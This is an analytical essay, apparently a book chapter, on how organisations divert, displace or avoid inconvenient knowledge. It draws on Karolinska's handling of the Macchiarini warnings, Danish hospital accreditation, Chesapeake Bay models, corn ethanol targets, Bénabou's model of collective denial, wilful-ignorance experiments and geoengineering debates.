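A hospital that suspended a surgeon after every complaint would soon have no surgeons. Managers have to reject many warnings, and they will sometimes be justified in rejecting a true one, because the evidence for it was poor at the time. To tell improper dismissal from sound judgement, one has to look at how they handled the warning, not at whether it later came true. Four questions help:

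- Would they have accepted evidence of the same quality for a conclusion they liked?
- Does their reason concern what the warning claims, or only who gave it and whose job it is to deal with it?
- Is there any evidence they could realistically receive that would change their minds?
- If the evidence is too weak to settle the matter, have they made the checks that the possible harm would justify?

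People can fail such a test and still be right about the facts. *Tension between scientific certainty and meaning complicates communication of IPCC reports* (Hollin and Pearce, 2015) analyses the press conference at which the IPCC presented its 2013 report on the physical science. The speakers used short-term rises in temperature to convey how certain human-caused warming was. When journalists asked about an apparent "pause" in warming over a similarly short period, the speakers said that such periods were not relevant. They were applying different standards to welcome and unwelcome evidence, and their mistake was to rely on short periods themselves. They still had good reason to reject the pause, because people often established it by starting from one unusually hot year, which, as a scientist quoted by Shaping Tomorrow's World points out, is not normal statistical practice.

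At Karolinska, the recruiters of 2010 also used a double standard. They set aside the doubts of four former colleagues as too vague, then welcomed the praise of a politician who was in a much worse position to judge a surgeon. They also believed that great pioneers always attract complaints, so no complaint could count against a man they already considered a great pioneer. Still, hiring him was not absurd, since the referees had praised his technical skill and he had not yet operated on anyone at Karolinska.

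By 2013 several patients had suffered complications. Complications in very ill people prove little about a new operation, so managers had reason to find out more. They could have asked an independent surgeon to review the patients' records, which would have taken little effort compared with the harm it might have prevented. The professors said the matter was too advanced for them, but that was as much a reason to be unsure of Macchiarini's success as of his failure. Karolinska nevertheless kept praising him.

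The managers' best defence is the ethics committee's decision. The head of a university cannot be an expert in every field and should normally be able to rely on a committee that exists to judge such accusations. But its ruling dealt with the complaint from abroad and was not an investigation of everything the critics had reported.

The external review removed that defence, because the head of the university had commissioned it himself and it supported the critics. He justified clearing Macchiarini by citing the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research, which allows doctors to try unproven treatments when no proven one works. This reason at least addressed the substance of the case, but medical specialists later testified that the patients' conditions were arguably chronic, or partly treatable in other ways. The exemption also could only have excused the operations,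 not any exaggeration of their success in Macchiarini's papers in *The Lancet*.

Karolinska's managers changed their reasons for rejecting warnings as the evidence grew. They rejected the early warnings as vague. When critics supplied hundreds of pages of detail, the managers said the issues belonged in another category, and when their own reviewer then found malpractice, they cited an exemption. Changing reasons is not always suspicious, since new evidence may need a new answer, but it is unclear from this record what evidence, short of a public scandal, would have persuaded them to act.

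## Diversion and displacement

Diversion spares people the work of repeatedly finding new reasons to reject warnings, which Karolinska's managers had to do. Once the booking firm's directors have their working group on staff morale, they can truthfully say that they are acting on the programmer's complaint. Flyvbjerg reports that Rayner calls such a group a "decoy activity", which keeps people from creating or sharing knowledge about the awkward subject.

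Displacement is harder to notice than diversion because the activity concerns the right subject. The firm's "confidence score" is about the March date, but the directors could work to raise the score while the software falls further behind.

### How a decoy meets the demand for action

Demands for action are usually vague, so when the programmers want the board to do something, setting up a morale group can count as a response. The group takes up time at meetings and lets the directors say they can't discuss the date until it has reported. The decoy also has to be close to the real issue. A new coffee machine would be an obvious distraction, but programmers with an impossible deadline probably are unhappy, so a morale group looks sensible and its members may work hard.

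For the same reason, a decoy is hard to tell from a sincere mistake. It helps to imagine the activity succeeding completely. Even if the morale group made every programmer cheerful, the system would still be late.

*What is wrong with evidence based policy* (Saltelli and Giampietro, 2017) argues that the deeper analysts go into one definition of a problem, the more their research distracts people from other definitions. One example is genetically modified food. Its defenders treat the dispute as being about whether the food is safe to eat, a question scientists have answered. But a 2001 study by Claire Marris and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that citizens were largely unconcerned about the risk to their own health. They had questions that no feeding trial could answer: who would benefit from the crops, who had decided to develop them, and whether regulators could stand up to large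 companies.

The safety research initially served a real purpose, because the food needed testing and some campaigners did say it was dangerous. It became a diversion when officials used it to answer people who had asked about something else.

Such an activity can continue for years without anyone planning it as a distraction. In *Explaining Ignoring*, Essén, Knudsen and Alvesson (2021) studied annual public reports that compared the results of Swedish health care providers. The reports were officially meant to help county councils see where care was falling behind and act on it. In the one medical specialty the researchers followed, through reports from 2008 to 2015, they found no example of anyone acting on the results. Yet doctors kept supplying data, officials kept publishing it, and everybody was happy with the system. Interviewees had apparently not seen the lack of action as a problem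 until the interviewer raised it.

### Eight years of work on a Danish quality model

In 2001 Danish health authorities began work on a system of accreditation, in which inspectors check hospitals against written standards. For *Om grænser for kvalitetsteknologier* (2011), the organisation scholar Morten Knudsen read the official notes, agreements and drafts from the next eight years, following each document's references to others. He found that the planners wrote mainly about the model's technical design and similar systems abroad. They discussed at most in passing which problem the model was supposed to solve, what it would cost, whether another approach would improve quality more for the same money, and the lack of evidence that accreditation improves care.

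Knudsen found these questions in publications that some of the main planners presumably knew. When the planners asked for comments on a draft in 2007, a typical respondent warned that hospitals would need time and money to adapt.

Deadlines helped keep the planners from asking whether the model was worth building and who would use its results. The model was due in 2005, then in 2006, 2007, 2008 and finally 2009. A planner who thinks she has six months left will reasonably put off such questions, and each new deadline gave the planners a reason to put them off again. But they ended up with four more years than they expected, so a shortage of time can't fully explain the omission.

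In *Forms of Inattentiveness* (2011), the full account of this research, Knudsen identifies five such habits and argues that organisations, though they need information, may also protect themselves against it. One habit was to substitute signs of knowledge for knowledge. The planners cited their consultations as a point in the model's favour, whether or not the comments had changed anything. They also excluded some kinds of experience. Their only outside consultant was a firm that produced similar models, and they involved practising clinicians mainly after settling the design.

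Knudsen relied on documents, so he could not rule out that the planners had discussed costs in meetings. Designing standards was also part of their job, so it is not a clear example of diversion. Flyvbjerg's summary of diversion includes "trying to ensure" that knowledge does not spread, but the Danish record can be explained without assuming that anyone tried to do this. The technical work still drew attention away from the question of whether to do it at all, so the case fits Rayner's notion if diversion need not be deliberate.

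### When a guideline stands in for good care

The finished model had 104 standards for hospitals, typically with four indicators each. One required that a hospital's buildings support its work and the safety of the people in them. The main indicator for this standard was that the hospital used plans for maintenance and supplies. Knudsen likens this to treating a plan to exercise more as evidence that someone is exercising more.

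For most standards, the decisive indicator was a written guideline. Outside inspectors need signs that last and mean the same thing everywhere, so they could not count a doctor's good judgement or the eye contact that reassures a patient. Yet Denmark's largest psychiatric hospital stated on its website that accreditation standards covered "all" the processes, structures and results that mattered. A hospital could in principle improve its guidelines and inspection results while its care got worse.

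In Rayner's terms, a manager who manages care guidelines instead of the care itself is engaging in displacement. Gatzweiler and colleagues write that organisations "pretend to tackle an issue", but a manager may sincerely believe that better guidelines mean better care, and she may often be right. Saltelli and Giampietro describe displacement without suggesting pretence, saying that the model becomes the end instead of the tool.

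According to *Against all odds*, the Danish government made the accreditation model mandatory for hospitals despite intense criticism from parts of the medical profession. *Attitudes towards accreditation among hospital employees in Denmark* (2017) reports that the government abolished accreditation in 2015 because of negative attitudes to it. Staff complaints were one way to bring facts that the model left out back into decisions, although doctors may have disliked the paperwork as much as the omissions.

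### A model of the Chesapeake Bay

Displacement usually develops in steps. People build a model to inform a decision, then set targets in the model's terms, then judge performance by the model, and eventually disregard facts outside it. The effort to clean up the Chesapeake Bay, on the American east coast, has gone through most of these steps.

Rivers wash nitrogen and phosphorus from farms and cities into Chesapeake Bay, where they feed algae and the water loses oxygen. Nobody can measure the runoff from every field in an area of 64,000 square miles, so scientists estimate it with computer models. In 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency used such a model to set pollution limits, which Chesapeake Quarterly calls a "pollution diet". The limit for nitrogen was 214.9 million pounds a year, and states had until 2025 to put the necessary measures in place. Officials also use models to assess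 progress. A state that pays farmers to plant trees along streams gets credit for the reduction the model predicts, which may differ from the actual reduction.

People disagree about whether officials have taken the last step. *Farmers Question Whether Chesapeake Bay Model Reflects Reality*, published by The BayNet, describes a letter in which state agriculture secretaries complained that the model's results "seem at odds with the water quality improvements we have observed". State and federal agencies had spent more than two billion dollars on farm runoff in a decade, and the secretaries thought farmers deserved more credit. If they were right, officials were trusting the model over observations of the water. But the secretaries had an interest in that conclusion, others disagreed, and a few dry years can make a bay look cleaner because less rain washes less pollution off the land.

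The modellers have also changed their model to fit the river, which they would have had no reason to do if they had displaced the problem. Their 2010 version relied on an assumption about the Conowingo Dam, whose reservoir had for decades trapped sediment and the nutrients attached to it. Chesapeake Quarterly's *Digital Bay Models Take Over* reports that they later rethought the dam's role, partly because of a tropical storm.

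### The energy in corn ethanol

A target can mislead even if everyone reports honestly. Suppose a fuel yields 100 units of energy and takes 80 units to produce. The country gains 20 units, but a target based on gross output counts all 100. The country would have to produce 500 units to gain 100. Now suppose producers double their output to 200 units by switching to a wasteful process that uses 95 units of energy for every 100 it yields. Measured by the target, the policy is now twice as successful, but the country's gain has fallen from 20 units to 10.

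Saltelli and Giampietro think something like this happened with ethanol from corn. They write that taxpayers spent hundreds of billions on a fuel that takes about as much energy to make as it provides. It can also increase emissions because of changes in land use, and some models showed lower emissions only under the assumption that biofuels would cut food production. They add that the knowledge was available long ago. In 1945 Samuel Brody, who studied energy and growth in farm animals, pointed out that turning every crop into fuel would not replace the petroleum then in use. But that would not be an objection to replacing a tenth of it.

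Their energy figure comes from a 2009 book that Giampietro co-wrote. The scientists David Pimentel and Tad Patzek published a more pessimistic one in 2005, while the US Department of Agriculture published much more favorable ones in 2002 and 2010.

| Estimate for corn ethanol | Energy used to make 100 units | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pimentel and Patzek, 2005 | 129 | −29 |
| Saltelli and Giampietro, 2017 | about 100 | about 0 |
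| Department of Agriculture, 2002 | 75 | 25 |
| Department of Agriculture, 2010 | 43 to 53 | 47 to 57 |

Farms and distilleries have become more efficient, but much of the disagreement is about accounting. Distillers sell the leftover grain as animal feed, and the fuel looks better if analysts assign some of the energy used to the feed. The range in the department's 2010 estimate comes from two ways of assigning it. In a 2006 *Science* paper, Alexander Farrell and colleagues compared six studies and concluded that those reporting a net energy loss had ignored by-products and used some outdated data. On this evidence, corn ethanol probably yields a modest energy gain, and Saltelli and Giampietro's description is too harsh.

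Farrell's team also found that making ethanol takes much less petroleum than making petrol does, because most of the energy comes from natural gas and coal. Gallons of ethanol are therefore a reasonable measure of progress towards importing less oil, even when the net energy gain is small, but a poor measure of progress towards slowing climate change. Supporters of the 2007 law that raised America's ethanol targets cited both goals. The law required ethanol from new plants to cause at least 20 per cent less greenhouse gas than petrol, including the effects of clearing land, but it exempted plants that were already operating or under construction. Ethanol from those plants counted towards the targets whatever its emissions, which is better evidence of displacement than the disputed energy balance.

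### Evidence-based policy and the economists' models

Saltelli and Giampietro direct their wider criticism at evidence-based policy, which began in medicine. Its early advocates wanted doctors to use randomised trials to find out which treatments worked, so as not to harm patients. Governments later extended the idea to policies they had not yet tried, often relying on cost-benefit analysis and mathematical models. A trial compares what happened to two groups of patients, whereas a model of a future policy depends on which effects analysts choose to include. Saltelli and Giampietro argue that analysts then treat everything they left out as uncomfortable knowledge.

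Some officials would respond by separating scientists more strictly from politicians. Saltelli and Giampietro think this is unrealistic, since the two work together in ministries and agencies where facts and values are already mixed. They would rather people compared several definitions of a problem before calculating anything, an approach they call quantitative story-telling.

They distinguish between using a model to simulate a policy and using it to justify one. They accept that a theorist may assume everything else stays the same, but call this assumption "reckless" in real policy. Their example is a kind of model that many central banks used before the 2008 financial crisis. It describes an economy of forward-looking households and firms responding to random shocks. The simplest versions had a single "representative agent" in place of millions of households. A household can't default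 on a loan to itself, so economists could not use such a model to study a wave of defaults. In 2010 a committee of the US Congress questioned Robert Solow and other economists about why these models had been of so little use in anticipating the crisis.

A failed forecast does not prove displacement, because central bankers also read market reports and talked to banks, and they may have missed the danger in those sources too. To show displacement, a critic would need to find officials who heard about reckless mortgage lending and set it aside because it had no place in the model, and Saltelli and Giampietro give no such example.

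Their public debt example has the same gap. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth was much lower in countries whose debt exceeded 90 per cent of national income, and advocates of austerity cited the figure. Saltelli and Giampietro say that researchers at the University of Massachusetts later traced the finding to a coding error, but that error explained only a small part of it. Most of the rest came from how Reinhart and Rogoff had selected and weighted the data. Either way, a minister who relied on the figure in good faith was misinformed. It would have been displacement if he had adopted the threshold for the sake of growth, then kept cutting debt to get below it after seeing that the cuts were reducing growth.

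### When is using a proxy displacement?

Decisions rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people care about. Doctors, for example, lower blood pressure to prevent strokes, and this is not usually considered displacement.

Goodhart's law is one explanation of how proxies fail. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. If the booking firm's board rewards a high confidence score, the programmers will learn to report one, and the score will no longer show how confident they are.

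Goodhart's law is about what happens to a measure, whereas displacement is about what managers pay attention to. If the directors notice that the score has become meaningless and go back to asking about the software, they have met Goodhart's law but avoided displacement. Ethanol can be a case of displacement without Goodhart's law. The number of gallons is still as good a measure of output when everyone is trying to produce more, but it never measured the net gain in energy. The two can also occur together. Around the Chesapeake, decision-makers have learned to manipulate the modelling process to influence who bears the burden of the cuts, which probably makes the results a worse guide to the state of the water.

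Displacement differs from ordinary use of a proxy in how people react when the proxy fails to track the problem. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A large American trial then found that two of the drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate, and doctors largely stopped prescribing them for this purpose. Relying on a bad proxy had terrible results, but it was not displacement, because doctors had kept counting deaths and changed their practice in response.

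This comparison is impossible if nobody can observe the thing itself. Rayner and Sarewitz, in *Policy Making in the Post-Truth World*, give the example of "percolation flux", the speed at which water moves through the rock around buried nuclear waste. Scientists estimate it with models and laboratory tests on small samples, then adopt one value for a whole site, although water behaves differently where the rock has more fractures. Nobody can wait thousands of years to see whether the waste leaks. Rayner and Sarewitz use the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's phrase "misplaced concreteness" for the temptation to treat such a number as a plain fact. The American Planning Association used the same phrase against Flyvbjerg's study of transport costs, although that study guarded well against the mistake by comparing forecasts with actual costs.

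### The case for models

Defenders of models reply that people who do without them simplify just as much. Saltelli and Giampietro quote the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who praises models as "blinders" that provide a frame by leaving things out. They also cite Paul Krugman's view that models discipline economists' reasoning and lead them to accept results they did not expect. Critics can also find the assumptions in a written model, whereas a minister who trusts his experience may be unable to list his own. Saltelli and Giampietro, for example, could object to the representative agent only because economists had put it in their equations.

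This defence works only if somebody can inspect the model. Saltelli told Tarran (2023), in *I would like modellers to be less ambitious in developing monster models*, that he wants modellers to build smaller models and users to go "assumption hunting", part of a procedure called sensitivity auditing. Some modellers agree with much of this. In *whether environmental modellers are wrong*, a researcher who studies uncertainty in environmental models replies to an earlier article by Saltelli and "heartily" accepts that modellers should be accountable, transparent and critical of their own results.

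*Climate Models as Economic Guides*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls models of the impact of climate policy "theorists' tools, not policy justification tools". That is too strict as a general rule. A government that can't cite a model still has to justify its policy, and relying on precedent or instinct may hide even more assumptions. A government could reasonably cite a model if it published the assumptions, showed how much the results change with them, and kept measuring whatever the policy is supposed to improve.

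To prove substitution, a critic needs records showing that people learned of a gap between the indicator and the problem, had no good reason to doubt it, and went on managing the indicator. Evidence that an institution relied on a model, or that the model was wrong, is not enough. Suppose the confidence score at the booking firm rises to 90 per cent in the same month that the supplier's engineers send a schedule ending in June. The directors have replaced the problem with the score if the minutes show them noting the schedule and then discussing how to raise the score to 95. If the minutes instead show them asking why the score and the schedule disagree, they are using the score as a proxy.

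## Why nobody breaks the silence: incentives not to know

Suppose the minutes show that the directors noted the supplier's June schedule and then moved on to the confidence score. Any director could have asked what the schedule meant for March. Rayner describes what such a board does but says little about why each director goes along with it.

One obvious reason people stay silent is that speaking up hurts the speaker more than it helps her. A director who insists on June will annoy the chairman and may lose her seat, while everybody at the firm shares the benefit of an honest date. This fear explains why people keep quiet about what they believe, but not why some of them seem to believe the official version.

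In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) points out that frightened people should still act on their real beliefs when nobody is watching. Employees of the energy company Enron held on average 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in its shares. They could have sold at nearly any point before it collapsed, but most never did. Bénabou also cites a study of mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 crisis. They were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than real estate lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. If they had only been pretending to believe in the housing market, they would have kept their own money out of it.

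### How denial spreads

In Bénabou's model, several people work on a joint project and all receive the same news about it, which is good with probability q. Each then decides whether to put in effort. Effort is worth H after good news and L after bad news, and L can be negative, meaning that carrying on does damage. A person's eventual payoff depends on her own effort, with weight α, and on the average effort of the others, with weight 1 − α.

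People in the model care about both the payoff and how it feels to look forward to it. After bad news, they can face the facts, stop working on the project and live with the dread. Or they can put the news out of their minds and stay hopeful, but then they will waste effort on a bad project. Denial can also have immediate downsides, such as the strain of avoiding certain colleagues.

They can't fool themselves completely. Someone who knows she always suppresses bad news learns nothing from remembering only good news, so she believes in the project only with probability q. That is still much more comfortable than knowing the news was bad.

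How much comfort she gets depends on what her colleagues do. If L is negative, colleagues who ignore the bad news and carry on make her prospects worse. The truth becomes harder to face, so denial spreads. If L is positive, their persistence helps her. Bénabou's example is a bank whose staff make ordinary home loans, which stay profitable in a mild recession. A loan officer there has less to dread if her colleagues keep lending, so she has less reason to deny the recession, and denial limits itself. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

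When L is negative, the same group can settle into either realism or denial if

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − α)(−L)

The left side is the comfort that habitual deniers lose because they can't fully trust their own good news. The right side is the damage each person suffers because the others carry on. If H is 10, L is −10 and good news has a 90 per cent chance, the left side is 2, and the condition holds when colleagues' efforts have more than a fifth of the weight in each person's payoff. If the chance of good news is only 70 per cent, the left side is 6 and the weight has to exceed three fifths.

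The groups most at risk are therefore those whose projects usually pay off but occasionally end in disaster, and whose members can't easily leave. Even these groups could go either way, facing bad news or denying it, only if their members care moderately about hope. Those who care very little about it will face bad news whatever their colleagues do, and those who care very much will deny it.

### Two managers with the same schedule

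Suppose the booking firm's sales director and operations director have both read the June schedule. Denying what it shows does either of them 4 units of harm, counting the effort of not thinking about it and the bad decisions that follow. If the sales director faces the truth, she will stop promising March to new customers, and the operations director's dread will be only 2 units. If she denies it, she will sign more contracts that the firm can't honour, and his dread will be 6 units. His choice affects her dread in the same way.

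| What each manager bears | If the colleague faces the truth | If the colleague denies it |
|---|---|---|
| **Facing the truth** | 2 | 6 |
| **Denying it** | 4 | 4 |

If both face the truth, neither wants to switch to denial, because neither would accept a loss of 4 to escape a dread of 2. If both deny it, the dread each escapes is 6, so a loss of 4 is worth accepting and neither wants to stop. Both are then worse off than if they had faced the truth together, even before the broken contracts, but neither can improve matters alone.

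A manager who is unsure what her colleague will do should deny the delay if she thinks he is more likely than not to deny it. A rumour or an early remark in a meeting could therefore lead managers at one firm to deny a delay while equally honest managers at another acknowledge it. An outsider who sees collective denial shouldn't conclude that the people involved are unusually weak.

Now suppose the project is worth continuing even if it finishes late, so a colleague's persistence helps. The dread might be 6 if the colleague gives up and 2 if he presses on. Each manager would then do better by facing the truth if his colleague is in denial, and by denying it otherwise. In the stable arrangement, one manager is in denial and the other keeps looking at the schedule.

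Harmful denial also spoils good times, because people who know that they and their colleagues suppress bad news can't fully enjoy good news. Bénabou shows that, for people who understand their own habits, the extra hope in bad times and the lost confidence in good times cancel out on average, leaving only the harm from their mistakes. A group that could choose in advance would choose realism whenever L is negative, but after the bad news arrives, the same people may all want to silence whoever repeats it. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the Trojan prophet whom nobody believed.

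### Following the boss

People in most organisations are less equal than the two directors. A worker may lose her job if her manager makes reckless investments, but he loses little if she works too hard on a doomed product. She therefore has far more to fear from his denial than he has from hers. In Bénabou's model, this makes attitudes spread from managers to workers. If the difference is large enough, workers face the facts when their manager always does and deny them when he always does.

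The Karolinska case does not fit this prediction easily, because four employees there kept warning about Macchiarini's operations for years while the managers above them looked away. Bénabou allows for dissenters who have different stakes or care less about hope, and employees who watched patients suffer may well have had different stakes from those who wrote press releases. But if any group that resists its leaders can count as having different stakes, the prediction loses much of its force. To test it, a researcher would have to measure those stakes before finding out who dissented.

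The model fits the managers at Karolinska better. Each public endorsement of Macchiarini would have made it more painful for the other managers to admit that he was harming patients.

The psychological assumption behind the model has good support. In experiments that Bénabou cites, people who learned how they ranked on an intelligence test adjusted their beliefs less after bad news than after good news, and a significant fraction paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the researchers assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank did not reflect the person's intelligence. The evidence about organisations is weaker. Bénabou wrote that no one had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a firm or market, and he relied on case studies and official inquiries.

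The main version of his model also assumes that everyone has seen the bad news. The two directors with the June schedule had seen it, but the original board, which had only the monthly report, had not. In a second version, people choose whether to find out at all. Ignorance again spreads when one person's ignorance adds to the risks for others, because they then have more to fear from finding out.

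### Declining free information

Laboratory experiments make it easier to study whether people turn down free information. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked participants to choose between two ways of sharing money with a stranger. Option A paid the participant six dollars and the stranger one, while option B paid each of them five. When participants could see all the amounts, 74 per cent gave up a dollar and chose B.

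In another version, a coin toss decided whether A would pay the stranger one dollar or five, with B paying the other amount. Participants could click a button to see the result for free. Grossman and Hua (2025) report in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* that 44 per cent never clicked. When A paid the stranger only one dollar, just 37 per cent of participants chose B, half the earlier figure. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

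Some participants may not have bothered to click, so Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, which meant that finding out took no extra effort. They also arranged the payments so that not even the experimenters could know who had chosen what. Fifty-three per cent still opened the folder that hid the stranger's payment, and all of them took the extra dollar. They had no audience to impress, which suggests that they were protecting their opinion of themselves. However, the experiment had only 54 participants, and about half of them were the strangers.

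*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined the results of many such experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Forty per cent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when experimenters gave it to them. Vu and colleagues read this as evidence that people look for excuses that let them keep a positive image of themselves.

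Individual studies vary widely around the average. Across 14 of the studies that Vu and colleagues included, Grossman and Hua found rates of ignorance from 16 to 73 per cent. People avoid information less when it costs less to get or when fairness costs them less, and more when they are under time pressure. Some experiments found no effect. One of them, *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game*, suggests a possible reason: in some settings people may not regard taking the largest bribe as a serious breach of a norm, so they may feel no guilt that they need to excuse.

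The motive is also in dispute. A participant who doesn't know the stranger's payment has no reason to turn down the extra dollar, so she will look selfish even if she was only bored. To separate the motives, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler had the same people make several kinds of decision (*Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, 2026). Some decisions divided money between the participant and a charity. Others divided it between two charities, so the participant had nothing to gain. In a third kind, one option was better for one charity and no worse for the other, so the choice was easy.

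About 23 per cent stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake and 20 per cent when it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the third kind of decision, 13 per cent still did not look. When participants' own money was at stake, 41 per cent of the choices to stay ignorant came from people who ignored information only in that situation, as an excuse-seeker would. Another 19 per cent came from people who also ignored it when dividing money between charities, perhaps because they disliked hard choices, and 33 per cent came from people who ignored it every time.

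Even the 41 per cent is probably too high. Only about half of the people in that group were generous when they knew the amounts and selfish when they could avoid knowing them. The others were selfish either way, so they had little need for an excuse. On these figures, the full pattern of excuse-seeking accounts for about a fifth of the ignorance.

Unlike these participants, a director who skips an attachment has colleagues, a reputation and a job to lose. *Expressive voting versus information avoidance* comes a little closer to her situation by comparing individual choices with group votes on climate protection. People chose selfishly more often when the harm to others was initially hidden, but the size of the difference depended on how the group decided. The laboratory results make it plausible that some directors would rather not know, but they don't show how many.

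### Chemicals that nobody tests

Sometimes the reason not to know is money. In the United States, a worker who sues the maker of a solvent she blames for her illness normally has to prove that the solvent caused it, which requires research. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (1997) argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that this rule rewards manufacturers who do not test their products.

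A made-up example shows how much a company can gain by not testing its product. A company has sold a solvent for twenty years and thinks there is a one in ten chance that it has caused disease for which a court could award 100 million dollars. If it has, the workers would have a 5 per cent chance of proving their case without a test and a 60 per cent chance with one. Even if the test were free, it would raise the company's expected damages from half a million dollars to 6 million. A test might also persuade the company to stop selling the solvent and so prevent future illness, but that would save it little in damages, because without a test future victims would also find it hard to win.

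Regulation can have the same effect. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that existing laws fail to require companies to assess the harm they might do, and penalise them with more regulation when they do assess it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, for example, an American company that obtained evidence of a substantial risk had to report it to the government, but did not have to test a new chemical before putting it on the market. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency looked for basic safety tests on nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest quantities. It found a full set for 7 per cent of them and none for 43 per cent.

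Wagner calls this situation an "ignorance equilibrium". A company that tests alone pays for the study and may have to warn its customers, while its rivals keep selling similar products that look safer because nobody has examined them. She adds that when the stakes are high, companies also spend money to discredit public research suggesting that their activities are harmful. In a later paper, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2024), Wagner notes that injured people need scientific information just to allege causation in their complaints, so a court may dismiss their case before they can see the company's files.

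Still, the lack of testing does not prove that each manufacturer chose ignorance to avoid lawsuits. Tests cost money, and a manager may never have thought to test a product that her predecessors had sold for decades. Companies also have reasons to test, since a large customer may insist on it and a court may treat deliberate avoidance as wilful blindness. Drug companies run expensive trials because they can't sell a medicine without them, so rules clearly affect how much companies find out, but that comparison doesn't show why a chemical company didn't test a particular solvent.

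An untested solvent is an example of undone science, but the same incentive can produce Rayner's kind of ignorance once someone inside the company suspects a problem. A company chemist who notices that several workers have the same rash may decide not to write it down, because her note could become evidence. The managers who set exposure limits then never hear about the rash.

### What would tell the two explanations apart

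In Rayner's cultural explanation, people miss awkward facts because they have learned a way of seeing that leaves the facts out. Bénabou and Wagner suggest people miss them because knowing would hurt or cost money. Both explanations can account for the silence at a board meeting, but they imply different outcomes when circumstances change.

| | If people have learned not to see | If people have reasons not to know |
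|---|---|---|
| **New staff arrive** | They pick up the same categories and miss the same facts | They miss the facts only if they have a similar stake |
| **Penalties rise** | Little changes unless the routines change too | Behaviour changes, but the direction depends on what the penalty is for |
| **The news becomes public** | People fit the news into the old picture, and change slowly | People may change suddenly, once denial or ignorance stops paying |

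The ignoring at Karolinska continued under a new leader, but this is weak evidence that culture was the cause. The new head of the university took over responsibility for its donations and reputation, so he had nearly as much to lose as his predecessor. In Bénabou's model of financial markets, people who already own more of a doubtful asset have a stronger motive to ignore warnings about it. A newcomer with nothing invested would therefore be a better test. If a new director with no stake in the March date also overlooks the delay, the monthly report explains it better than her motives do.

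Higher penalties can increase denial. Suppose a regulator announces a large fine for late delivery. For the two directors, the dread might rise from 2 and 6 to 5 and 9, while the harm from denying rises only from 4 to 4.5. Each would then deny the delay whatever the other did. Bénabou finds that when people's fates are closely linked, worse news can push a realistic group into denial in this way. If the regulator instead fined directors for ignoring a written warning, raising the harm from denying to 7 while the dread stayed at 2 and 6, both would face the truth.

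If the cultural explanation is right, neither fine would do much by itself, because a director who doesn't know she is missing something can't respond to a penalty for missing it. The fines might work indirectly, by making the firm redesign its report.

Publicity would change the directors' behaviour by changing what each expects of the other. Both already know about the June schedule, so they would learn nothing new about the software from a newspaper article. But once the sales director thinks the operations director will probably admit the delay, she is better off admitting it too, and both could stop denying it within a day. For a chemical company, by contrast, publicity removes the legal advantage of ignorance, and Wagner's work suggests that the company would then start attacking the research.

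People whose culture has merely taught them not to see a problem should take longer to change, but slowness alone is weak evidence that culture is the cause. *Partial ignorance*, a review of research on individuals, proposes that people who can't avoid inconvenient information limit their exposure to it, look for contrary information or interpret it in ways that suit them. These responses closely resemble what Rayner calls dismissal, and they are motivated. At Karolinska, managers kept defending Macchiarini after the first newspaper reports and gave way only after a much larger scandal. They may have been slow to see the problem differently, or the early reports may not have hurt them enough to make them change their position.

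One experiment suggests that routines and motives both keep people ignorant. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, changed only what happened if participants in the money-sharing game did nothing. The share who stayed ignorant was 45 per cent when they had to click to learn the stranger's payment, 25 per cent when they had to click either way, and 3 per cent when they had to click to avoid the information. They stood to gain the same amount in all three versions, so the default made the difference, as Rayner would expect. But Grossman and Hua report that people readily overcome the default when ignorance no longer gives them an excuse to be selfish, which is hard to explain by habit alone.

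The booking firm's board may be in a similar position. As long as the monthly report has no finishing dates, a director who would rather not know about the delay doesn't have to do anything to remain unaware of it.

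## What is kept out of view in technology governance: geoengineering, automated decisions and AI

The booking firm's programmers already knew that the system would be late. But with a new technology, perhaps nobody knows the important facts yet, and governments have to decide whether to let researchers look for them. Much of the dispute over solar geoengineering, which Rayner wrote about in his last decade, concerns that decision.

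### Both sides appeal to ignorance

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the most-studied version, aircraft would release tiny reflective particles 20 to 25 kilometres up, imitating the effect of large volcanic eruptions. According to Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026), past eruptions and climate models show that the average temperature could start to fall within months. But the carbon dioxide would stay in the air, so the oceans would keep acidifying, and the suppressed warming would return quickly if the releases suddenly stopped.

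In *To know or not to know?* (2015), Rayner observed that people invoke ignorance both to justify geoengineering research and to oppose it. Supporters argue that we know too little and that only research can change that. Opponents argue that nobody could ever learn enough to justify the risk, and that not knowing how to do geoengineering protects people from the temptation to try.

Opponents argue that research would produce no useful knowledge and that it would tempt people to spray the particles. These arguments are compatible if engineers could learn from research how to spray the particles, but nobody could learn what would happen to the monsoon. They seem to conflict because useless research should not tempt anyone.

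In his 2014 working paper of the same title, Rayner sets out to explore what this disagreement implies for the sociological study of ignorance. The disagreement is hard to fit into his own four strategies, because opponents of the research openly recommend a kind of ignorance and give their reasons, which people who deny or dismiss knowledge do not usually do.

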